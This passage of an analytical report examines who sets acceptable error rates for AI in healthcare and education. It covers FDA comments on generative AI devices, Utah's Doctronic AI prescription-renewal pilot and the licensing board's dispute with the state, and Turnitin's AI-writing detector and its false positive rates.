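The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering a wide variety of advice. RAPS is a professional society for people who work in regulation.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is largely true of the underlying model. But Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model, and only tests on each hospital's own patients could show that.

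The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight in its response. Elsewhere, it has asked for firmer limits. According to Medical Economics, the AMA wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, and wants the FDA to review any tool that does either. Such a ban avoids having to choose an error rate, but it would also keep out a chatbot that turned out to be better than the care its users could get.

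The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports ranking devices by risk but doesn't want a high rank to automatically trigger a particular kind of FDA review. It also wants the agency to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know how their products fail, so it would be valuable to have them help design the tests. It would be less appropriate for them to help choose the passing score, since a lower one would save them money.

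For device companies, one of the proposal's main attractions is the offer of less testing before sale. Innolitics told them that if they answered only one of the FDA's 26 questions, it should be the one about that trade.

The FDA also invited comments from consumers and the public. Patients have the most to lose from a lax threshold, but a strict one would also harm some of them if it kept a useful device off the market. Written comments are a poor way to find out how much risk patients would accept, because they come mainly from people with the time and knowledge to answer technical questions. A panel of patients could instead hear the evidence and compare specific options, much as residents of Cambridge did for recombinant DNA.

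None of these positions is likely to become a rule soon. The FDA says *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the agency took years to issue key guidance and made policy partly by approving individual products. If it does so again, the first few companies to apply could strongly influence what counts as good enough.

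### Who pays for an error and who sets the limit

The providers' demand to hold developers responsible does not settle who should set the threshold. If the FDA allowed one serious error in 10,000 uses, a device that stayed within that limit would still injure some patients, and a court or legislature would have to decide whether the device's maker, the hospital or the doctor should compensate them.

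Liability can influence the error rate even if no regulator sets a limit. Suppose a product makes 10 serious errors a year, each injuring a patient and costing its maker $1 million in compensation. Halving the errors would save the maker $5 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on improvements. If only one injured patient in 10 found out and sued, the saving would fall to $500,000. Patients who don't know that an AI contributed to their care are unlikely to sue over it, so liability alone would probably leave too many errors.

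The AMA treats liability and standard-setting as separate questions. In its 2025 position, it wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors and to make physicians full partners in setting standards. Limiting liability obviously benefits doctors, but it is reasonable when they have no practical way to detect an error. They should still be liable if they ignore a clear warning. Making them full partners in setting standards makes sense whoever pays the compensation, because they know which errors injure patients.

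The FDA's decisions can also affect who pays when a device injures a patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's strictest form of review, blocks many injury claims under state law. Manufacturers generally don't get this protection for devices that go through the 510(k) process. If the FDA gave premarket approval to an AI device with a lax threshold, patients could therefore face more errors and have fewer ways to recover their losses.

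## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a state AI office against the medical licensing board

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, waived some state rules in an agreement with Doctronic. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which has nine doctors, three physician assistants and two members of the public, says it learned of the agreement only afterwards. Most of its members asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused.

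### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorised it to run a regulatory sandbox, in which a state relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time and studies the results. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. In this case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

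All three parties had signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) by October 24, 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. In it, the licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI when it renews prescriptions. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely because the doctor is the named prescriber on renewals but doesn't deal with the patients. The office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which isn't quite accurate for that doctor. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

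To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Eligible drugs range from melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding.

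Doctronic argued that renewals take up doctors' time in a state where all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It also cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. Utah officials said the study helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). But treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% of cases the treatment plans matched even though the diagnoses differed.

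### Three phases without a pass mark

Doctronic wrote the testing plan, and the state made it part of the agreement.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful delivery to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
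| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case. For 1,000 patients, that means at least 1,000 reviews instead of about 100.

The agreement names these measures but sets no minimum score for Doctronic on any of them. Utah did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians have to agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Tools ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate, according to the office's FAQ, and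 a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. Because Doctronic's agreement has no such number, the office has to judge for itself whether the results are good enough.

The office has since made phase two harder to reach. Doctronic could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250, along with the office's approval. If the groups follow the agreement's drug list, which has at least nine classes, moving them all to phase two would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. The change is sensible, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets are weak evidence of how well Doctronic handles blood thinners, but it still can't rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious error in 250 blood-thinner renewals, they could be 95% confident only that the serious error rate was below about 1.2%.

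The FAQ also denies that companies set their own safety benchmarks, since the state has to approve whatever they propose. In Doctronic's case, the company proposed most of the original safeguards and its physicians do much of the judging:

| Safeguard | Who proposed it | Who judges whether it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Three phases of physician review | Doctronic | Doctronic's physicians review the cases, and the office decides whether to move to phase two |
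| List of eligible drugs | Doctronic, after which Utah clinicians recommended removals | The office and the licensing division |
| Passing difficult cases to a physician | Doctronic | The AI applies the triggers, but patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician |
| Monthly reports on renewals, complaints and harm | The state | The office |
| Extra checks for riskier drugs | The office, in May 2026, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns | Doctronic has to document the checks for the office |

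Doctronic knows its own product, so it is well placed to draft safeguards, and the state did change some of them. The lack of a pass mark is a bigger weakness, because neither the public nor Doctronic can tell beforehand what result would stop the pilot from advancing.

### The board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter to the office on April 20, 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner checks whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether side effects or interactions have appeared. Without that assessment, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The members supported exploring AI in medicine but said people with medical backgrounds had to review every proposal before launch. They accused the state of letting "AI or other financial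 motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect said "no, you don't have a say in it". None of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor, according to the same report, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The state refused the next day. The heads of Utah's Division of Professional Licensing and its AI office wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The legislature had told the AI office to run such tests, and the board's role was advisory.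 They also denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, and promised to show the board the data and consult it about future proposals.

The point about physician review is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address phases two and three. In phase two, a patient could already be taking the wrong drug by the time a physician looked at the case, and in phase three, no physician would look at most cases. The office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it would first have to notice a problem.

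The board also has a fair complaint that the state didn't consult it before launching the pilot. Outside clinicians did advise the office, but the office chose them itself. In its proposal, Doctronic had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it. The state could easily have consulted the board first.

The state had its own procedural complaint, that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. On May 21 the board unanimously ratified the letter in public, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board's two public members had not signed the letter in April. Both explained why at the meeting, but the minutes omit their reasons.

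Other groups took the board's side. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the suspension in May. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June. It accepted that AI could help with routine administration but urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, effective and fair. It said that a request for more pills can give a doctor the chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It also warned of automation bias and said that nobody had settled who would be responsible if a patient were harmed.

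### Who defines the standard of care

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. Courts use it to decide malpractice cases, usually with the help of medical experts, so doctors already do much to define it. The board was claiming a similar role in defining the standard for AI. Its members know how a missed drug interaction can harm a patient, which an office of AI specialists has to learn from others.

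The board also described what a doctor ought to do at each renewal, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, described what often happens. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent test results. Online doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office concluded that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a stricter standard than several existing services.

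This is a strong argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, but a busy doctor's careless renewal isn't a good standard either. The office also undermines part of its comparison by conceding in its memo that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can see the patient and notice things that a chatbot can't, and that missing information matters most for chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients mainly have.

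The office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical records or arrange a free video appointment, to recommend these steps, or to leave the pilot unchanged. It chose to recommend them and to have Doctronic record why patients declined. It reasoned that a requirement would add only a little safety, that several established services renew prescriptions with comparable information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. It also noted that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement might exclude the people the pilot could help most.

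The office expected little extra safety because the drug list already excluded those for which records matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of a patient's first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions about bleeding, a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. It also recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. By November the office had removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

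Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several of these drugs, so their criticism seems to have made the pilot safer even though the medical board had no vote. This supports giving professionals a formal role in deciding which errors are dangerous and which patients need a doctor.

It is a weaker argument for giving them a veto. Doctors earn money from appointments that AI might replace, and they aren't harmed when a patient runs out of medicine and can't get an appointment. The office's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those deaths are related to renewals, but a board that considered only the harm from bad renewals would miss the harm from late ones. According to Doctronic's proposal, Utah had already extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, pharmacists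 and other professionals to reduce its doctors' workload.

National medical bodies haven't supplied a standard for autonomous AI either. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that, at a special meeting on June 18, the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treated AI as a tool for clinicians and didn't cover systems acting alone. The Utah Medical Association said AI should not replace care. Board member James Sutton, a physician assistant, complained that the state had begun by asking how to do this rather than whether to. The State of Utah's slides for the board listed further gaps, including no framework for judging an AI's competence and no standard way to report near misses.

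The board and the office have since set up a joint working group. The office says it now presents proposals to the group for comment before approving them. That is roughly what the board asked for in April, except that the state still makes the decision.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the shares but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. The last column applies the shares to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

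| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 69% of cases passed on | 193 |
| Physician found the AI too cautious | 31% of cases passed on | 87 |

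When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the extra information unnecessary, which raised agreement from 91% to 97%.

The 97% figure is somewhat generous because the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 596 of the 720, or 83%. The state could reply that doctors often disagree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a reasonable benchmark, but these reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has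 started an independent review.

Whether the results are good enough depends on both the counting rule and the pass mark. Doctronic would miss Legion's 98% mark by either count. Utah's pilots in which an AI treats new conditions, such as mild acne, need at least 95% agreement before they can move to lighter review. Doctronic would meet that mark only if the state counted second opinions. The pilots may define agreement differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much room for judgment remains when a contract sets no pass mark.

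For about 22 of the 720 renewals, neither physician gave approval based on the information the AI had collected. In phase three, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals, so on average they would see one or two of those 22. The other 20 or so would go to the pharmacy without physician review, although a pharmacist might object.

Most of those 22 might do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic used a published scale to grade the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and rated them "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The results are encouraging, but Doctronic assigned the grades itself, and a physician reviewed every renewal and so probably stopped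 the worst ones.

Outside security testers also examined the system and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that the system had firm blocks against dispensing controlled substances.

### Why agreement is not the same as a good outcome

The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to act independently. The main reason is that the reviewing physician judges the case from the information the AI collected. Suppose a patient taking metformin for diabetes feels well and doesn't know that their kidneys have begun to fail, which can make the drug dangerous. Surescripts lists the drugs the patient has collected, but not their kidney tests. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same answers and agrees, and the case counts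 as a success in the pilot.

Smith made a similar point at the May meeting, saying that patients may leave out part of their medical history, by accident or on purpose. Automation bias among the reviewing physicians could also raise the agreement rate.

A physician may also disagree with a renewal that would have helped the patient. If the physician asks for a blood test and the patient can't get one for a month, the patient may go that month without a blood pressure drug. The 87 cases per 1,000 in which the AI was too cautious could involve such delays. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which is reasonable as long as a Doctronic physician promptly takes over the case.

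The state would have to follow patients after the renewal to find out whether they do better. It could compare their hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. An independent doctor could also check a sample of cases against the patients' full records, which would reveal problems that neither the AI nor the first reviewer could see. The office plans to measure benefits in later phases. It acknowledged in its status update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, languages and round-the-clock availability.

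It makes sense to check basic safety before studying adherence. However, a serious harm such as a bleed might appear months after a renewal. If the office allows the AI to act before a physician reviews the case, it should at least know what happened to the patients from phase one.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its 12-month agreement ran until October 2026. As of November 25, the office's FAQ said that any continuation requires a decision by the office, but it did not mention an extension or a move to phase two.

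The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine and therefore a matter for the states, and they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the product falls within the FDA's jurisdiction. The FDA's decision not to intervene doesn't mean it has found the product safe, so for now Utah's office is the only government body testing whether it is.

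Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it too cautious. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes eventually to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Both changes might help patients, but a system tuned to approve more would not be quite the same as the one physicians reviewed in phase one. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* about such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without repeating the original scrutiny, TechTarget reports. The office has since put Mello on its advisory group. A simple remedy would be to restart the count of 250 after any change that makes the AI more likely to approve renewals.

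Utah's sandbox has since grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. The office told the board that it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate. It now has stricter rules than the ones Doctronic agreed to. Outside evaluators must examine new proposals, and the office's FAQ says that a severe adverse event in the pilots that treat new conditions triggers an immediate return to full physician review.

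By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted sandboxes for AI in healthcare, and seven more states were considering them, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). A sandbox lets a state gather evidence before it changes the law for everyone, and a small pilot with full physician review is a fairly safe way to do so. But a company that can choose among states may prefer the one that requires the least. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for AI that resemble a medical licence. Utah is considering a version of this, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline the AI afterwards.

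## AI-writing detectors: an error rate chosen by the vendor and borne by students

Utah's medical board complained that the state had consulted it too late. Universities had a similar complaint in April 2023, when the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin added a tool that estimates how much of a paper AI wrote. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023) says customers got less than 24 hours' notice, couldn't switch the tool off at first and couldn't see how it worked. Turnitin had also already decided that the tool could mistake a student's own writing for AI in up to one paper in 100.

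### How a detector scores a paper

AI-writing detectors rely on patterns in wording, since language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can check a detector's result the way a teacher can check a plagiarism report, because there is no copied passage to look at.

Turnitin gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences that score above a cut-off count as AI-written, and the paper's overall score is the percentage of such sentences. If that percentage is below 20%, teachers see only an asterisk. The tool doesn't score papers with fewer than 300 words of ordinary prose.

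Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that raising the cut-off reduces false accusations but lets more AI writing through. Suppose a student's formulaic essay scores 0.7 and a chatbot's essay scores 0.6. A cut-off of 0.8 clears both, and any cut-off low enough to catch the chatbot's essay, such as 0.5, also accuses the student.

### How Turnitin settled on 1%

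When Turnitin launched its AI-writing detector, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, set out the goal of a false positive rate below 1%, so that teachers would not falsely accuse students. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, she also acknowledged that a small risk remained. Turnitin says it is "comfortable with" missing some AI writing as a result. In its example, a paper that the tool scores at 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written, in which case the tool would have missed 23% of the AI text (15/65). The example doesn't show how many entirely AI-written papers go undetected.

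Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) revised its claims. The tool's results in real use had differed from those in the laboratory, so the company ran it on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. False positives were more common when the tool reported less than 20% AI writing. Turnitin restricted its 1% claim to papers above that level and gave no rate for those below it. It also raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 and changed how the tool treated the first and last sentences of a paper.

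The company also reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, meaning that a person wrote about four of every 100 sentences the tool highlights. A false positive rate usually means the share of human-written sentences that the tool highlights, which could be much lower or higher.

Turnitin consulted teachers about how to display the scores. They opposed hiding scores below 20% because they wanted to use their own judgement, so Turnitin marked those scores with an asterisk. It later hid them anyway, which seems right because they are the least reliable. But neither its 2023 update nor its current FAQ mentions asking students or universities what false positive rate they would accept. Students can't see their own result unless a teacher shares it.

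Chechitelli said in Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) that almost 98% of institutions using Turnitin had the detector enabled by July 2023. Turnitin had switched the tool on for them, so this isn't good evidence that they agreed with the 1% rate.

A university might have chosen the same rate if Turnitin had asked. The company at least treated a false accusation as worse than missing AI-written text, and it now tests each new version on 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. Turnitin is still certifying its own product, but outsiders can check its false-accusation rate far more easily than Pieces' rate of severe hallucinations, because any university with old essays has plenty of writing that is almost certainly human.

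### What 1% means for a flagged student

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them. If the detector catches 85% of those (an assumed figure) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, it flags 94 essays, nine of them by innocent students. A flagged student is then about 90% likely to have cheated, though a teacher who hears "1% false positives" may think the figure is 99%.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of flagged students |
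|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 85 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 4% | 85 | 36 | 30% |
| 20 | 1% | 17 | About 10 | 37% |
| 500 | 1% | 425 | 5 | 1% |

The same detector's flags are much less reliable in an honest class than in one where half the students cheat. A teacher usually doesn't know which kind of class they have.

The first row is close to what Turnitin saw in 2023. According to Campus Technology, the tool flagged 10.3% of the first 65 million papers as at least 20% AI-written. If it caught 85% of AI-written papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 11% of the papers were AI-written and about 580,000 were wrongly flagged. Turnitin's actual false positive rate may be well below 1%, in which case fewer papers were wrongly flagged.

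The risk also adds up over a degree. A student who writes 40 essays, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style changes little between essays. If so, fewer students would ever get a false flag, but some would get several.

### What independent tests found

The best-known evidence against detectors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only about 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. The likely cause was the TOEFL writers' narrower vocabulary, which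 makes text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices, the rate fell to 12%, so using AI made these essays less likely to be flagged.

Turnitin responded that its own tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Liang and colleagues cautioned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model. Their result is therefore not a sound basis for estimating the error rate of a detector sold in 2026.

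Recent commercial detectors do much better on human writing. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and résumés, and on matching passages written by four AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions of detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) both used abstracts of academic papers.

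| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7% | Pangram 1–3%, GPTZero 0.3–3% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | 0–1% with a simple prompt, 10–18% when the AI imitated an author |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 19%, GPTZero 44% of AI rewrites |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram 0.02% (one of 5,000) | Pangram 26–45% of AI rewrites, depending on the field |

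These results are good evidence that at least some detectors can recognise human writing. But none of the four tests used student essays or Turnitin's detector. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University gave Turnitin 81 essays, and it flagged none of the entirely human ones. Even if all 81 had been human, that result could show only that the false positive rate is below about 4%. On mixed essays, Turnitin tended to overstate small amounts of AI writing and understate large ones.

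A school that picks the wrong detector can get far worse results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, collected by an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by humans raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so a student can't write in a way that satisfies every detector.

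An average error rate can also hide unequal risks. If a tenth of students face a 5% false positive rate and the rest face 0.5%, the average is 0.95%. Turnitin could then meet its target even though some students were ten times as likely as others to be falsely flagged. The company says it included second-language writers in its training data, but its FAQ gives no separate error rate for them.

Honest students who use some AI are a harder problem. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The researchers then put the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, and both detectors missed about 96% or more of them. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then disguises the text.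 However, the prompt asked for rewriting rather than grammar fixes, so some universities would forbid what the researchers call light editing. Humanizers also vary. Jabarian and Imas found that a different one fooled GPTZero about half the time but rarely fooled Pangram.

### Universities that switched the detector off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after several months of testing it and talking to the company and other universities. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* records a similar decision that November, on the recommendation of a faculty advisory board.

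Washington State University cancelled its use of Turnitin's AI detection software in February 2026. It had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024. Davis (2026), a vice provost, wrote in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* that a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That estimate assumes that humans wrote every piece. If AI wrote a tenth of them, the number would be about 1,340, which hardly weakens the argument. Davis also cited students' growing distress over accusations.

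Some of the teachers objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the university's faculty forum, complained that the administration had cancelled the tool mid-semester without involving the Faculty Senate. The university already banned accusations based only on a detector, and some teachers had found a flag useful as a reason to compare a paper with the student's earlier work. The Senate conceded in its reply that teachers should have had more warning. Turnitin had imposed the detector on universities with similarly short notice.

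By October 2026, US universities were turning away from AI detectors, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Some universities had reasons other than error rates. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton declined to renew its contract over concern that Turnitin used students' work to train AI, which the company denies. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the university left Turnitin on legal advice after the company changed its contract terms.

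The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025) found other colleges renewing their Turnitin subscriptions year after year. Anna Mills, a writing teacher, still uses detection alongside other strategies. In *A brief update*, she tells students that she will look closely at what they have shared about their writing process and may ask to meet them before giving a grade. In autumn 2025 she saw significantly more flags than before and wondered whether Turnitin had changed its algorithm, but she had no way to tell whether the software or the students had changed.

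### Whether the teacher really decides

Turnitin tells its critics that it supplies data and teachers make the decision. It advises teachers not to act on the score alone. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that detection should be a "kick-off to a conversation" between teachers and students.

This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect test, and many teachers follow it. The Senate at Washington State replied that teachers there generally didn't rely on a detector alone. Davis reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI ended in "not responsible" findings because the accuser had offered no evidence besides the detector. Cases that reach a hearing may not be typical, and some of those students may have cheated. But these accusations went ahead even though the university prohibited relying on the score alone,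 so Turnitin's advice by itself is unlikely to prevent such accusations elsewhere.

Turnitin reported in 2023 that educators had difficulty interpreting its figures and were unsure what to do about a flag. Educators also have no equivalent of the patient's record, which a doctor can use to check an AI's summary.

A second piece of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the detector. Suppose a teacher questions all 94 flagged students about their essays, wrongly concludes that 5% of the innocent ones cheated, and correctly identifies 80% of the guilty ones. On average the teacher would then accuse 68 guilty students and fewer than one innocent one. The teacher's impression that an essay sounds like AI is much weaker support, because the detector may have reacted to the same polished sentences.

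Teachers without a detector make mistakes too. Davis cites research in which even experts mistook at least 4% of human texts for AI writing. If a university turns off its detector and teachers rely on instinct again, false accusations might increase, though fewer accusations would probably look scientific.

### What courts have decided

In January 2026 a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, had used AI to write a history essay. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby's professor had given it a zero and reported him, and the university had ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied the charge and submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written.

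Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found that the university had ignored those results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but in its notice to Newby, the office said the professor had found him responsible. Turnitin leaves the decision to the teacher, but at first the professor and the office each seem to have relied on the other to make it.

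According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience. Marber did not rule on the detector's accuracy or on what error rate would be acceptable. The ruling requires Adelphi to follow its own rules and consider the student's evidence, though a free detector's score of 0% is not strong evidence either.

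Other students have been less successful. A federal judge denied an injunction to a student who had been suspended for a year and alleged discrimination as a non-native English speaker (Archer's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*). A state appeals court upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a doctoral student after graders had noticed unfamiliar terms and a suspicious style in the student's work. The graders' own judgement started that case, so banning detectors would not necessarily have prevented it. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, advises universities not to treat a detector as decisive and to let students challenge its reliability at a hearing.

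### Letting universities set the rate

Jabarian and Imas propose that the institution choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, and then adjust the detector's cut-off to meet it. In their test, Pangram met a cap of 0.5% and still caught nearly all the AI text, while GPTZero and Originality.ai missed considerably more under the strictest caps. They recommend a conservative cap for education. Turnitin's FAQ explains how administrators can switch its detector on or off but mentions no way for them to change the cut-off.

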